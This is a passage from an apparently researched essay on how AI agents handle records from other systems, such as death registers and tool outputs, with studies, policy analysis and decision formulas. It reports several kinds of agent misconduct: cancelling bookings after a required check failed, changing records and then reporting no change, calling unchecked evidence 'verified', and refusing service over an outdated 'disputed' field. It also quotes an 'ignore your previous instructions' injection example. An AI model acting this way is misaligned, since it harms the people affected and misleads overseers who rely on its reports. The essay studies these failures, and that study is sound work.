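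The instructions told the agent to gather evidence with tools before answering, which explains the first query but not why the agent stopped there. The near-total agreement may also be specific to Qwen. Two other models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and OLMo 2, agreed with the classifier on only 53% and 60% of papers, and were less accurate as a result. All these models are much smaller than those companies sell for office work. Misclassifying a research paper harms nobody, so the test can't show whether an agent would take more care with a decision about someone's pension.

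### When the tool is wrong

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models by corrupting what their tools returned. They reported two rates:

- The *adoption rate* is the share of cases in which the agent's final answer used the false content, among cases where a tool had returned it.
- The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool, in at least two of three attempts.

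The false content was plausible. Search results named Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. A summary of a famous paper on the Transformer, the design behind most language models, misstated the technique the Transformer uses. The code tool returned results that were too large or too small by a factor of up to two, and half of them had the wrong sign.

| Tool | Task | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
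|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second AI model | Summaries of 45 documents | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs code | 300 calculations | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

When the search results gave an answer that belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents still adopted it 12.6% of the time.

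An agent searches the web when it doesn't know something, so a high adoption rate isn't necessarily a fault. The override rate is a better measure of misplaced trust, but it is hard to judge without knowing how often the tool is normally wrong. Suppose a model does 85% of its sums correctly without help, a code tool returns the right result 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. When only one of them is right, it is the tool 95% of the time. If the tool is right only 70% of the time, that falls to 29%. Always following the tool is sensible in the first case and harmful in the second, and an agent can't tell from a bare label which case it is in.

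Larger models also had the problem. Yang and colleagues gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and found adoption rates of 49 to 59% and override rates of 33 to 40%. The individual figures are rough because there were so few questions. The override rate for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 55%.

The agents did worst in a test where they couldn't see the evidence. They answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using only a second model's reading report. Changing one decisive sentence in the report led them to the matching wrong answer in 94.7% of cases. A bank that receives the word "deceased" is in much the same position, since it has the conclusion but none of the records behind it.

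### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Some agents gave false answers even after noticing that something was wrong. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning that led to false answers. In the calculation task, the reasoning of two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these cases, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across the search and calculation tasks, agents that gave a false answer warned the user only 4.2% of the time, or 1.5% excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned users unusually often.

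These figures cover only the cases that ended in a false answer and leave out those where the doubt led to a correction. The evidence is also thinner for models from other companies, which release only summaries of their models' reasoning. For the two GPT models, the summaries mentioned a conflict in 4 to 15% of cases. Even so, a doubt can appear in an agent's reasoning and be missing from its answer. If the answer goes into a database field, the doubt stays in a log that may go unread. In Robodebt, the lawyers' warning similarly disappeared between one official document and the next.

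Models can preserve qualifiers, however. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested whether models that summarise patient notes would repeat unconfirmed diagnoses that another model had added. They repeated some, almost always as possibilities, and stated at most 0.6% as confirmed. The notes already contained the word "possible", and a summary has room for it. An agent that must return a single figure would have to add the qualifier itself.

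### A check that covered something else

Agents can also accept a tool's verdict on a question the tool never examined. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair the agent should do what the user asks, and in the other it has a reason to stop. One task was to reconcile heart-rate peaks with location data and a symptom log. The location data placed the user at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes, which the researchers intended as a sign of faulty data. The agents' verification tool checked only whether the times lined up.

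None of the models tested on this task raised the problem. Some called the tool, accepted its approval and reported the evidence as verified. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment", which was true but didn't address the locations. Others offered an explanation, such as that the user was "likely in transit". That is plausible, since 7 km in ten minutes is 42 km an hour, an ordinary driving speed. The more revealing mistake was to treat approval of the times as approval of the locations. Social Security staff invite the same mistake when they call a relative's unchecked report of a death "verified".

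In another task, the researchers instructed the agent to cancel a booking only if a check on the traveller succeeded, and made the check return an error. Of the seven models compared, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 received the error and cancelled anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cancelled without running the check, and Claude Opus 4.7 looked at the user's account instead and cancelled on that basis. An agency that used such an agent to verify matches before ending benefits would need to confirm that the verification had taken place.

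In a third case, a record had the status "disputed", but two other fields showed no current dispute. Nine of eleven models read the fields together, treated the dispute as over and completed the task. Kimi and Claude Sonnet 4.6 relied on the word "disputed" and refused. The person concerned would have lost a service because of an old entry.

The researchers chose these cases to illustrate distinct kinds of failure, so the cases don't show how often each kind happens. Across the whole benchmark, the best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions of a task correctly in 59.5% of pairs. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only in a tool's result, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received that result.

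The agents were also no more careful when an action would have consequences. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something, such as deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that were only requests for information. So an agent that defers to a label on a research paper may not become more careful when the label affects someone's income.

### Customer files and a status line

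No published experiment seems to have given AI agents benefits or insurance records with a wrong status field. Two experiments come close, one with customer accounts and the other with a status line about technical documents.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, used a simulated online shop whose agents look up customers by name and postcode. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one making the request, like the two women called Maria Keller. The shop's lookup tool returned only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose account it was, and revealed some of the other customer's details in about nine out of ten. Two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

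Changing the lookup tool made a large difference. These figures are for customers who knew their street address, averaged over whether the stranger came first or second:

| What the lookup returned | Wrong account changed | Stranger's details revealed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Nothing until the customer's street matched | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

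The agents completed 66.0% of the tasks when the files contained no second customer, so checking the street did not lower the completion rate in this test. The zeros result from the design, because the tool never showed the agent a stranger's account. The simulated customers were truthful, but a real shop would have to allow for a caller who knows somebody else's address.

In a second set of tests, the agent had to do something irreversible, such as cancel a flight for a named passenger. When one reservation matched, 36 earlier models went ahead 80% of the time. When the search showed one reservation but reported two matches, they still went ahead 54% of the time. Showing both reservations reduced this to 20%. The newest Claude and GPT models opened the second reservation every time and never cancelled the flight.

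These results seem to conflict with Wang and Vemuri's finding that larger models defer more. One difference is that the count of two, which served as a warning, came with the search result, while the warning score required a separate query. The newest models are also far more capable than any Wang and Vemuri tested. Even so, when the search returned one reservation and did not indicate that there was another, the newest models went ahead in 93 to 100% of cases.

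More capable models can't solve that last problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read is the same in two situations, it must act equally often in both until it asks a question. If a bank's agent can read only "deceased", it can't treat a living Maria Keller differently from a dead one. It would need other information, such as the date of her last visit to the counter, or have to contact her.

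The experiment with a status line is by Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*. They asked four models to judge whether an answer cited an internet technical standard that a later one had replaced. The models could read the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. In some versions they also received a line from a register of replacements, from which the researchers had deleted half the entries. For those standards the register wrongly gave the status "in force", much as a death file with a missing entry implies that someone is alive. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each model caught:

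| Model | Texts only | With "in force" | With "no replacement recorded" | With "in force" as an unverified note | With "in force" and a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Adding one line from the register made Gemini 3.1 Pro miss 22 outdated citations that it had caught by reading the texts. The wording "no replacement recorded", which was literally true, caused nearly as many misses. Most of the misses came with no comment, partly because the reply form had no code for a conflict between the register and the texts. When the researchers added one, Gemini used it in 14 of the 24 cases, but the other models rarely or never did.

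With a complete register, the models caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations, and three of the four stopped raising false alarms about standards still in force. An organisation whose records are nearly always correct therefore gains from an agent that follows them. But such an agent catches very few of the errors in the records, and catching those errors is presumably why the organisation wanted a check.

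*Claim Laundering* (2026) provides similar evidence, using records of an agent's earlier actions. Four models in three settings received a record and an observation that contradicted it. In all 12 combinations of model and setting, some part of the record shifted the model's decision more than the observation did. When the record contained an unsuccessful action and a false claim of success, the models stopped work in 84 to 96% of cases, as if they had finished.

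None of these experiments gives an error rate for a benefits office, because their customers, flights and standards involved no real person's income. They may also understate how hard it is to override a false output. A model can override a false search result about the first animal to orbit the Earth because its training data included the answer. It has no such information about whether a particular pensioner is alive, and her status can change at any time. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted false answers more often for facts that change quickly.

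### Warnings and instructions

In the last two columns of the table on technical standards, telling the agent that the record may be wrong worked for three of the four models, but the false alarms also came back. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 valid standards when it had only the texts, none when it had the status line, and 10 when the same line appeared as an unverified note. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models had gone back to judging by the texts alone and had not learned to weigh the two sources against each other.

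Reliability labels had less effect in Yang and colleagues' search test. Six models adopted 75.4% of the false results when there was no label, 70.3% when every false result was labeled "Low" reliability, and 71.5% when the label was a numerical reliability of 0.10. The labels probably had less effect because the search agents found the same false answer in whatever they looked up and had no other source to use, whereas the judges of technical standards could consult both texts.

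The same six models also received different instructions:

| Instruction | Search: adoption | Search: accuracy when the tool was right | Code: adoption | Code: accuracy when the tool was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare the result with what you know | 67.6% | 90.9% | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Verify conflicts by using the tool again | 70.0% | 94.2% | 30.4% | 99.9% |
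| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.6% | 99.9% |

Asking agents to verify results gave the best balance, but they still adopted 70% of the false search results. Their extra checks used the same corrupted tool, so they weren't independent. Verification would probably help more if the agent could consult a different source, as Texas could have done by comparing its list of suspected non-citizens with its licensing records.

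Instructions to be careful can also make models complete fewer ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues told three models to refuse or ask whenever a request was unclear or the evidence conflicted. The share of cases in which Gemini 3 Flash correctly held back rose from 44% to 75%, while its success on ordinary tasks fell only from 92% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, went from 79% to 93% on the first measure, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 76% to 56%. Adding the instruction resembles moving a threshold, except that the effect varies by model.

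*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4.1 saw false earlier evaluations of items it had previously classified correctly. About 10% of its answers changed to the wrong label. A warning removed the average loss of accuracy, but the test was small and the true effect could be about five points either way. Withholding the earlier evaluation avoids the problem, but that isn't possible when the agent's task is to act on the label. The rules proposed for such agents therefore deal mainly with what must accompany a label and what the agent may do with it.

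### How people compare

People also follow a machine's labels, but the evidence varies greatly with who they are and what they are doing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays small sums for short online tasks, and asked them to make judgments in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing something close to their normal work found much weaker evidence of bias, and these included all four that found none.

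The survey suggests that participants paid by the task have little reason to examine a recommendation. In the annotation experiment described earlier, extra work made people less likely to correct the AI, which fits that explanation. Results from paid volunteers may therefore exaggerate how readily a trained caseworker would defer. But a caseworker with hundreds of labels to approve in a week has the same reason to hurry.

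It is hard to say whether people or agents defer more, because none of these studies gave both the same cases, and their measures differ. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), which reports an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations, including correct ones. An override rate would be more informative, but researchers would have to ask people for their own judgment before showing them the label.

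Investigators at Michigan's unemployment agency were working in their own field, yet the state later reversed nearly half of the fraud findings they had handled. This suggests that expertise isn't enough to catch a system's errors. An investigator who relied on the same wage figures and rules as the software had little more information for checking its findings than an AI agent has when its lookup tool shows only one of two matching customers.

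## Rules for AI agents that receive labels from other systems

An agent that can read only the label "deceased" can't find out that the pensioner is alive. The organisation that deploys the agent decides what else it can read, what it may do alone and when it has to ask. The companies that train the models also give them general instructions, but these deal mainly with whose orders to follow and much less with whether to believe a record.

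### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by source (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds an application, then the user's. Text returned by a tool has no authority by default, so if a web page contains the sentence "ignore your previous instructions", the model should continue its task. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the edition of 29 October 2026 with an earlier one and finds the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

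The ranking protects against hidden commands, but "deceased" isn't a command. The bank, which has authority as the developer, gives the command to freeze a dead customer's account. The label only meets the condition in that command, so an agent that freezes the account of a living customer labeled "deceased" has followed the ranking correctly.

A new section of the 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Consider context carefully", comes closer to addressing labels from other systems. It covers files, tool results and memories of earlier conversations, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German trade site. A model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh how useful the information is against the risk that it is out of date or misread. When a matter is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the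 model should state its assumption or ask. In the Spec's example, an agent that pays invoices automatically asks before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed.

The case of a customer who is recorded as dead and then visits the bank counter resembles that invoice. A new record conflicts with older information, the action is hard to undo, and asking takes little effort. But the invoice agent asks the person who would lose the money, while a bank's agent would ask the bank about a loss that falls on the customer. Care, one of the Spec's five core values, covers people like the customer in general terms. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

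Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves models without guidance in difficult cases. The invoice example arguably has an obvious answer too. In a harder case, the death file is right 998 times in 1,000, nothing else in the account looks odd, and the customer may need the money for medicine. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can override. OpenAI says its released models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

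Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) likewise asks Claude models to treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, not orders. It also says that Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be more sceptical of unreliable websites. Claude should be especially careful before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. If another AI agent relays an approval it had no power to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved. It would make sense to treat the word "verified" in a death record the same way, as a report that somebody verified the death.

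An official death register is more like an established tool than an unreliable website, so Claude would normally accept an entry unless there were clear evidence against it. The constitution doesn't specify how clear the evidence has to be, or whether less evidence is enough when acting on the entry would do more harm. Anthropic could settle this in more detailed guidelines, since *Claude’s new constitution* lists tool integrations among the subjects they may cover.

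### Five steps before acting on a label

The errors in earlier sections suggest a procedure that an organisation could give its agent:

1. Find out what the label measured, who produced it and when. "Deceased" may come from a widow's report, an unanswered letter or a computer match. If the agent can't find out, it should treat the label as a prompt to check.
2. Work out whether the next step is reversible and who would bear a mistake. A bank can remove a note from an account at any time. A pharmacy can restore a customer's cover the next day, but can't undo a day without insulin.
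3. Look for conflicting evidence in a source that doesn't copy the same upstream system.
4. Before an adverse action, check with the person or an independent source, or escalate the case to someone with the power to decide it.
5. Record that the agent relied on the label, and whether anything confirmed it.

Current agents do worst at the third step. Liu and colleagues sorted the reasons for an agent to stop into eight kinds. When the reason was conflicting evidence, the 17 models handled both versions of a task correctly in 28% of pairs on average, compared with 67% when the agent lacked a tool it needed.

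The order of the steps also matters. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In about 9 to 10% of the tasks where GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 should have left something unchanged, they changed it and then reported that they hadn't.

The fifth step prevents one error from looking like two pieces of evidence. Suppose a bank freezes an account because of a Social Security entry. A credit bureau that later sees both the entry and the frozen account may conclude that two sources agree. If the bank has recorded "relied on Social Security entry, not confirmed", the bureau can see that there is only one source. The note also lets the bank find the accounts it should reopen when Social Security corrects its file. According to KIberblick, the Model Spec contains a similar idea for conversations, where models should keep what a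 user said separate from what the models inferred.

### Chow's rule

The fourth step needs a limit, because an agent that checks everything saves nobody any work. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* examines when a program that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, should reject a case instead of answering. The program estimates the probability of each possible answer. It gives the most probable answer if its probability is at least a set threshold, 1 − t, and otherwise rejects the case and leaves it to a person. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors for the same share of rejected cases.

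If a correct answer costs nothing, t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. For example, if it costs 1 cent for a person to read a rejected character and 20 cents to correct a misread one, t is 0.05, so the program should answer only when it is at least 95% sure. Chow also showed that t is the rate at which additional rejections prevent errors, so at t = 0.05, rejecting 100 more borderline characters prevents about five errors.

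The same reasoning works for an agent with a label. Let e be the chance that the label is wrong, H the harm of acting on a wrong label, and c the cost of checking. Acting at once costs e × H on average. Checking costs c whether or not the label is right, and if the check always finds the error, no harm follows. The agent should therefore check when:

e × H > c

Dividing by H gives e > c / H, which is Chow's rule with t = c / H.

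Real checks find only a share d of errors, so a check prevents d × e × H of harm and is worth doing when d × e × H > c. Looking up the same death file a second time has a d close to zero, which makes that check worthless however little effort it takes.

The option to check also changes the earlier calculation about Maria Keller, whose entry had a 0.93 probability of being right. With W, the harm of stopping a living woman's pension, at 19 times M, the harm of continuing to pay a dead woman's, the threshold for stopping payment was 0.95. Now suppose that a check costs a tenth of M:

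- Stopping the pension costs 0.07 × 19M, or 1.33M.
- Continuing to pay it costs 0.93M.
- Checking costs 0.1M.

Checking is clearly best. Stopping the pension without a check does less harm only when (1 − p) × 19M is below 0.1M, which requires p above about 0.995. So when a cheap check is available, the threshold for taking adverse action without it rises from 95% to 99.5%.

### How much doubt a sign of life should raise

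An agent can estimate e from the register's record of errors and whatever else it knows about the person. About 0.22% of the death entries Social Security made in 2025 later proved wrong, so the odds that a new entry is wrong start at about 1 to 454. The agent then multiplies those odds by the ratio of how likely its evidence would be if the person were alive to how likely it would be if the person were dead.

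Suppose a bank's agent receives a death entry for a customer and looks at what has happened on her account since the recorded date. A wrongful freeze does $2,000 of harm, and a telephone call costs $15, including the risk of waiting a day if she has died. The harms, costs and ratios are invented:

| Evidence since the recorded death | Times likelier if she is alive | Chance that the entry is wrong | Average harm of freezing at once |
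|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has not looked | 1 | 0.22% | $4 |
| A card payment, which a relative could have made | 8 | 1.7% | $35 |
| A call in which she passed the security questions | 100 | 18% | $361 |
| A visit to the counter with her passport | 1,000 | 69% | $1,376 |

After the security call, the entry is still probably right, because wrong entries are so rare. But the chance that it is wrong is now 18%, and phoning the customer is worthwhile once that chance reaches 0.75% (15 / 2,000). Evidence only 3.4 times as likely if she is alive as if she is dead would be enough to reach that threshold. So the agent has good reason to phone her before freezing her account, even if it still believes she has died.

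With the 0.4% error rate estimated earlier for ordinary reports, the chance of error would be about 29% after the security call and 80% after the visit.

The ratios are the weakest part of the calculation. A ratio of 1,000 would be right if 5% of living customers visited the counter in a given week and an impostor or a clerk's mistake produced such a visit for one dead customer in 20,000. A bank could measure these rates from its own records, but it would have to avoid counting related evidence twice, since a widower who uses his late wife's card once will probably use it again.

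A lack of account activity can also be evidence. If 98% of living customers use their accounts each month, and 10% of dead customers' accounts show some activity, then a month with no activity cuts the chance that a "deceased" label is wrong to about one in 20,000. A living customer in hospital would also leave their account unused, so the bank can't apply that average to everyone.

The answer also depends on whose losses the agent counts. The customer bears nearly all of the $2,000, so a bank that considered only its own costs might never call. An organisation whose mistakes cost more than about $6,800 each should call about every entry, even without conflicting evidence, because 0.22% of that sum is $15, the price of a call. Adrienne Wells-Chapman received $100,000 in hospital bills, which suggests a health insurer should nearly always check before ending someone's cover.

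### The agent's judgment, a fixed check or a better record

An organisation that left all of this to the agent would be relying on its instructions and training. Instructions to be careful had mixed results in the experiments described earlier, and training hasn't done much better. Yang and colleagues used examples to train three open models to prefer answers that resisted a false search result over answers that adopted it. The largest improvement was in a Qwen model, which went from adopting 83.1% of the false results to 78.4%, but it became slightly less accurate when the results were right. Other training methods sometimes made models adopt more false results.

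A *deterministic gate* is fixed code that compares each action an agent proposes with stored records, then allows it or rejects it with a reason. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates in a simulated airline whose booking software carried out any properly formatted request, even one the airline's policy forbade. With OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures left a wrong record without an error message.

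Four gates raised the share of tasks that the model completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave nearly the same gain. The model also became more consistent, succeeding on all five attempts at 26% of tasks, up from 8%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though that test was not repeated.

They also checked whether each blocked action deserved it. This audit included a fifth gate that they had left out of the main test:

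| Gate | Actions blocked | Rightly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a booking only if the policy allows it | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Apply the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Apply the rules for the cheapest fares | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain. It worked even when a customer lied to obtain a forbidden cancellation, because it checked the booking record, not the customer's claims. Agents with gates handled that task correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them at most once in 16. However, the baggage gate blocked 40 legitimate changes. A gate's rejection is also a label, so someone has to measure how often it is wrong.

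Gates work only where stored records are enough to answer the question, which is a serious limit for death entries. A gate that allowed freezes whenever the status was "deceased" would have approved freezing Wells-Chapman's account, because the status itself was wrong. A useful gate would have to check something else, such as activity after the recorded death or a logged call to the customer.

The Privacy Act's conditions for acting on a computer match would work well as code. A gate could keep a benefit from ending until the match has been verified, notice has been given and the reply period has run out. Such a gate would have stopped the agents in the earlier experiment that cancelled a traveller's booking after the check on the traveller had failed. It couldn't detect a clerk who ticked "verified" without looking. Reddy and colleagues let an action go ahead if the gate crashed, which avoids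 needless blocks in an experiment, but a pension agency should hold the action in that case.

Even a crude check can be valuable. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, three models tried to send $5 million by bank transfer when they should have stopped, and only the low balance in the simulated account prevented it. OpenAI has added a separate check before its always-on agents act, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

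Checks can also correct labels that describe the agent's own actions. When a tool returns an error, the agent may conclude that its action failed, even if the action went through and only the reply was lost. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana simulated this in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), with agents that activated customer accounts and recorded invoices. At the highest fault rate, agents that just retried duplicated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. Adding code that first checked whether the action had gone through reduced both figures to 20%.

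Each figure rests on only 25 runs with one small model. The code could return done, not done or unknown, and when the result was unknown, it waited and checked again. Many status fields have no value for unknown, so an unsettled case has to be recorded as yes or no. The researchers also warn that their check fails when it reads an out-of-date copy. An agency that "verified" a death against another agency's copy of the same file would have the same problem.

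The third place for a safeguard is the data itself. Instead of "deceased", the pension agency could send the bank a fuller record about Maria Keller:

- Category: possible match to a list of deaths
- Score: 0.93
- Basis: name and birth year agree, postcode differs
- Source: list of deaths, with its date
- Confirmed by: nobody

The bank could then set its own threshold, based on the consequences of its mistakes. It would still have to interpret the score correctly, as the probability that two entries describe the same woman. The list itself could also contain mistakes.

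Extra fields don't help much if the agent ignores them. Yang and colleagues told six models to consider the source of each search result and attached a source name to the false ones. The models adopted 72.4% of the false results attributed to Wikipedia and 71.1% of those attributed to the social network X, so they treated the two sources almost alike. The way a result arrived could matter much more. The models adopted 40.2% of wrong calculations that came from a tool, but only 1.8% of the same ones when the user supplied them, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

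These results support combining the safeguards. The upstream system would send the score, the source and a note that nobody has confirmed the match, and a gate at the bank would block any account freeze based on an unconfirmed match scoring below 99.5%. The agent would still judge evidence the gate can't process, such as a letter from the customer's daughter. The bank can write the gate itself, but the pension agency would have to change its database to send the fuller record, and it has little reason to do so while others suffer the consequences of its errors.

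### Should an agent override an official record?

There are good reasons for an agent to defer to the register. Suppose an agent examines a million death entries, of which 2,200 are wrong, and doubts 80% of the wrong entries and 1% of the right ones. It would then doubt 1,760 wrong entries and 9,978 right ones. Even an agent this accurate would be mistaken in 85% of the cases where it disagreed with the register.

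That isn't quite enough to judge the overrides, because the two mistakes do different amounts of harm. If wrongly freezing a living customer's account does more than 5.7 times the harm of leaving a dead customer's account open, the agent's overrides still do more good than harm on average. For Maria Keller's pension, the assumed ratio was 19.

But overriding a label causes other problems. If a bank's agent treats a customer labeled "deceased" as alive without telling anyone, Social Security doesn't learn of its mistake, and her pharmacy still can't fill her prescriptions. Different agents will reach different conclusions about the same person, much as Indiana's county officials did about the same kind of voter. An agent that can override a record is also a target for people who want it changed, including thieves who use dead customers' accounts. The override can itself be a hidden decision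 with no procedure for appeal, whereas someone who disagrees with an official register can at least find out which agency keeps it.

An agent that always obeys the register, on the other hand, repeats every error in it, and so do all the other agents that consult it. The mistakes no longer average out, and the person gets the same wrong answer everywhere. Even at Social Security, which keeps the register, staff have to tell some claimants that a death entry isn't wholly reliable and can't serve as evidence of death.

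The argument from accountability also depends on somebody having made a decision that the agent can defer to. In the dispute over citizenship checks, the federal government said Texas had made the decision, and Texas said it never cancelled a registration based on the federal response alone. An agent that defers to a label like that does not protect anyone's authority.

An agent's response should therefore depend on how the label was assigned. If a court or an official weighed the evidence about a person, the agent should follow the result and report any doubts to whoever can reopen the case. If a program assigned the label and no one reviewed it, the agent can ask a question first without contradicting anyone. In both cases, it can hold off on an adverse action without declaring the register wrong.

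Holding off can also do harm, however. Someone already drawing a pension keeps receiving payments when an agent does nothing, but an applicant is left with nothing. Officials in Telangana held Bismillah Bee's application for a ration card for four years before refusing it, and an agent that only declined to act on "ineligible" would also have left her hungry.

### Escalation, and what happens when the queue is full

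Passing doubtful cases to a person avoids the worst results of both policies. The agent only has to recognize that a case is doubtful, not decide it, and a person with the authority to decide remains responsible. In the million-entry example, the agent would send 11,738 cases to staff, and 15% of them would be real errors, compared with 0.22% of the register as a whole.

It is tempting to make the agent more sensitive so that it catches more errors. The table compares the two settings, assuming that each review should take half an hour, that staff who keep up recognise 90% of the errors they see, and that overwhelmed staff recognise 30%:

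| | Agent doubts 1% of correct entries | Agent doubts 5% of correct entries |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries escalated, out of 2,200 | 1,760 | 2,090 |
| Correct entries escalated | 9,978 | 49,890 |
| Share of escalated cases that are errors | 15% | 4% |
| Work needed for proper reviews | about 3 years for one person | about 13 years |
| Errors that staff find | 1,584 | 627 |

The more sensitive agent escalates 330 more errors, but staff find 957 fewer. The recognition rates are invented, but the direction of the result is plausible because reviewers who approve 96 of every 100 cases soon expect the next one to be fine. In the formula, a longer queue lowers d, the share of errors that a check finds. When staff time is fixed, a longer queue also raises c, since each review displaces another. In that case, the agent should rank cases by e × H, the chance of error times the harm, so that staff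 see the most serious ones first.

Many cases don't need staff, because the bank can check whether the customer is alive by texting or calling her. This costs less than half an hour of an investigator's time, and it works as long as the bank doesn't treat an unanswered message as confirmation of her death.

An agent also has to make sure someone receives the case. In Liu and colleagues' tests, when agents should have refused or asked a question, they held back from the action without ever explaining why in 17.8% of cases. Nothing went wrong in the records, but nobody knew there was a question to answer. In a benefits office, such a case could sit untouched until the applicant complained.

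The organisation also has to decide in advance what happens when nobody reviews a case in time. If the agent freezes the account after 24 hours without a reply, it is treating the reviewer's silence as approval, much as claimants' silence was treated as fraud in Michigan. If the agent waits indefinitely, applicants may go without food. The safer default is whichever outcome is easier to reverse. For the bank, that usually means leaving the account open, perhaps with a limit on large withdrawals. For an applicant with nothing to live on, it may mean paying a provisional benefit until someone reviews the case, even though some of that money will go to people who turn out to be ineligible.
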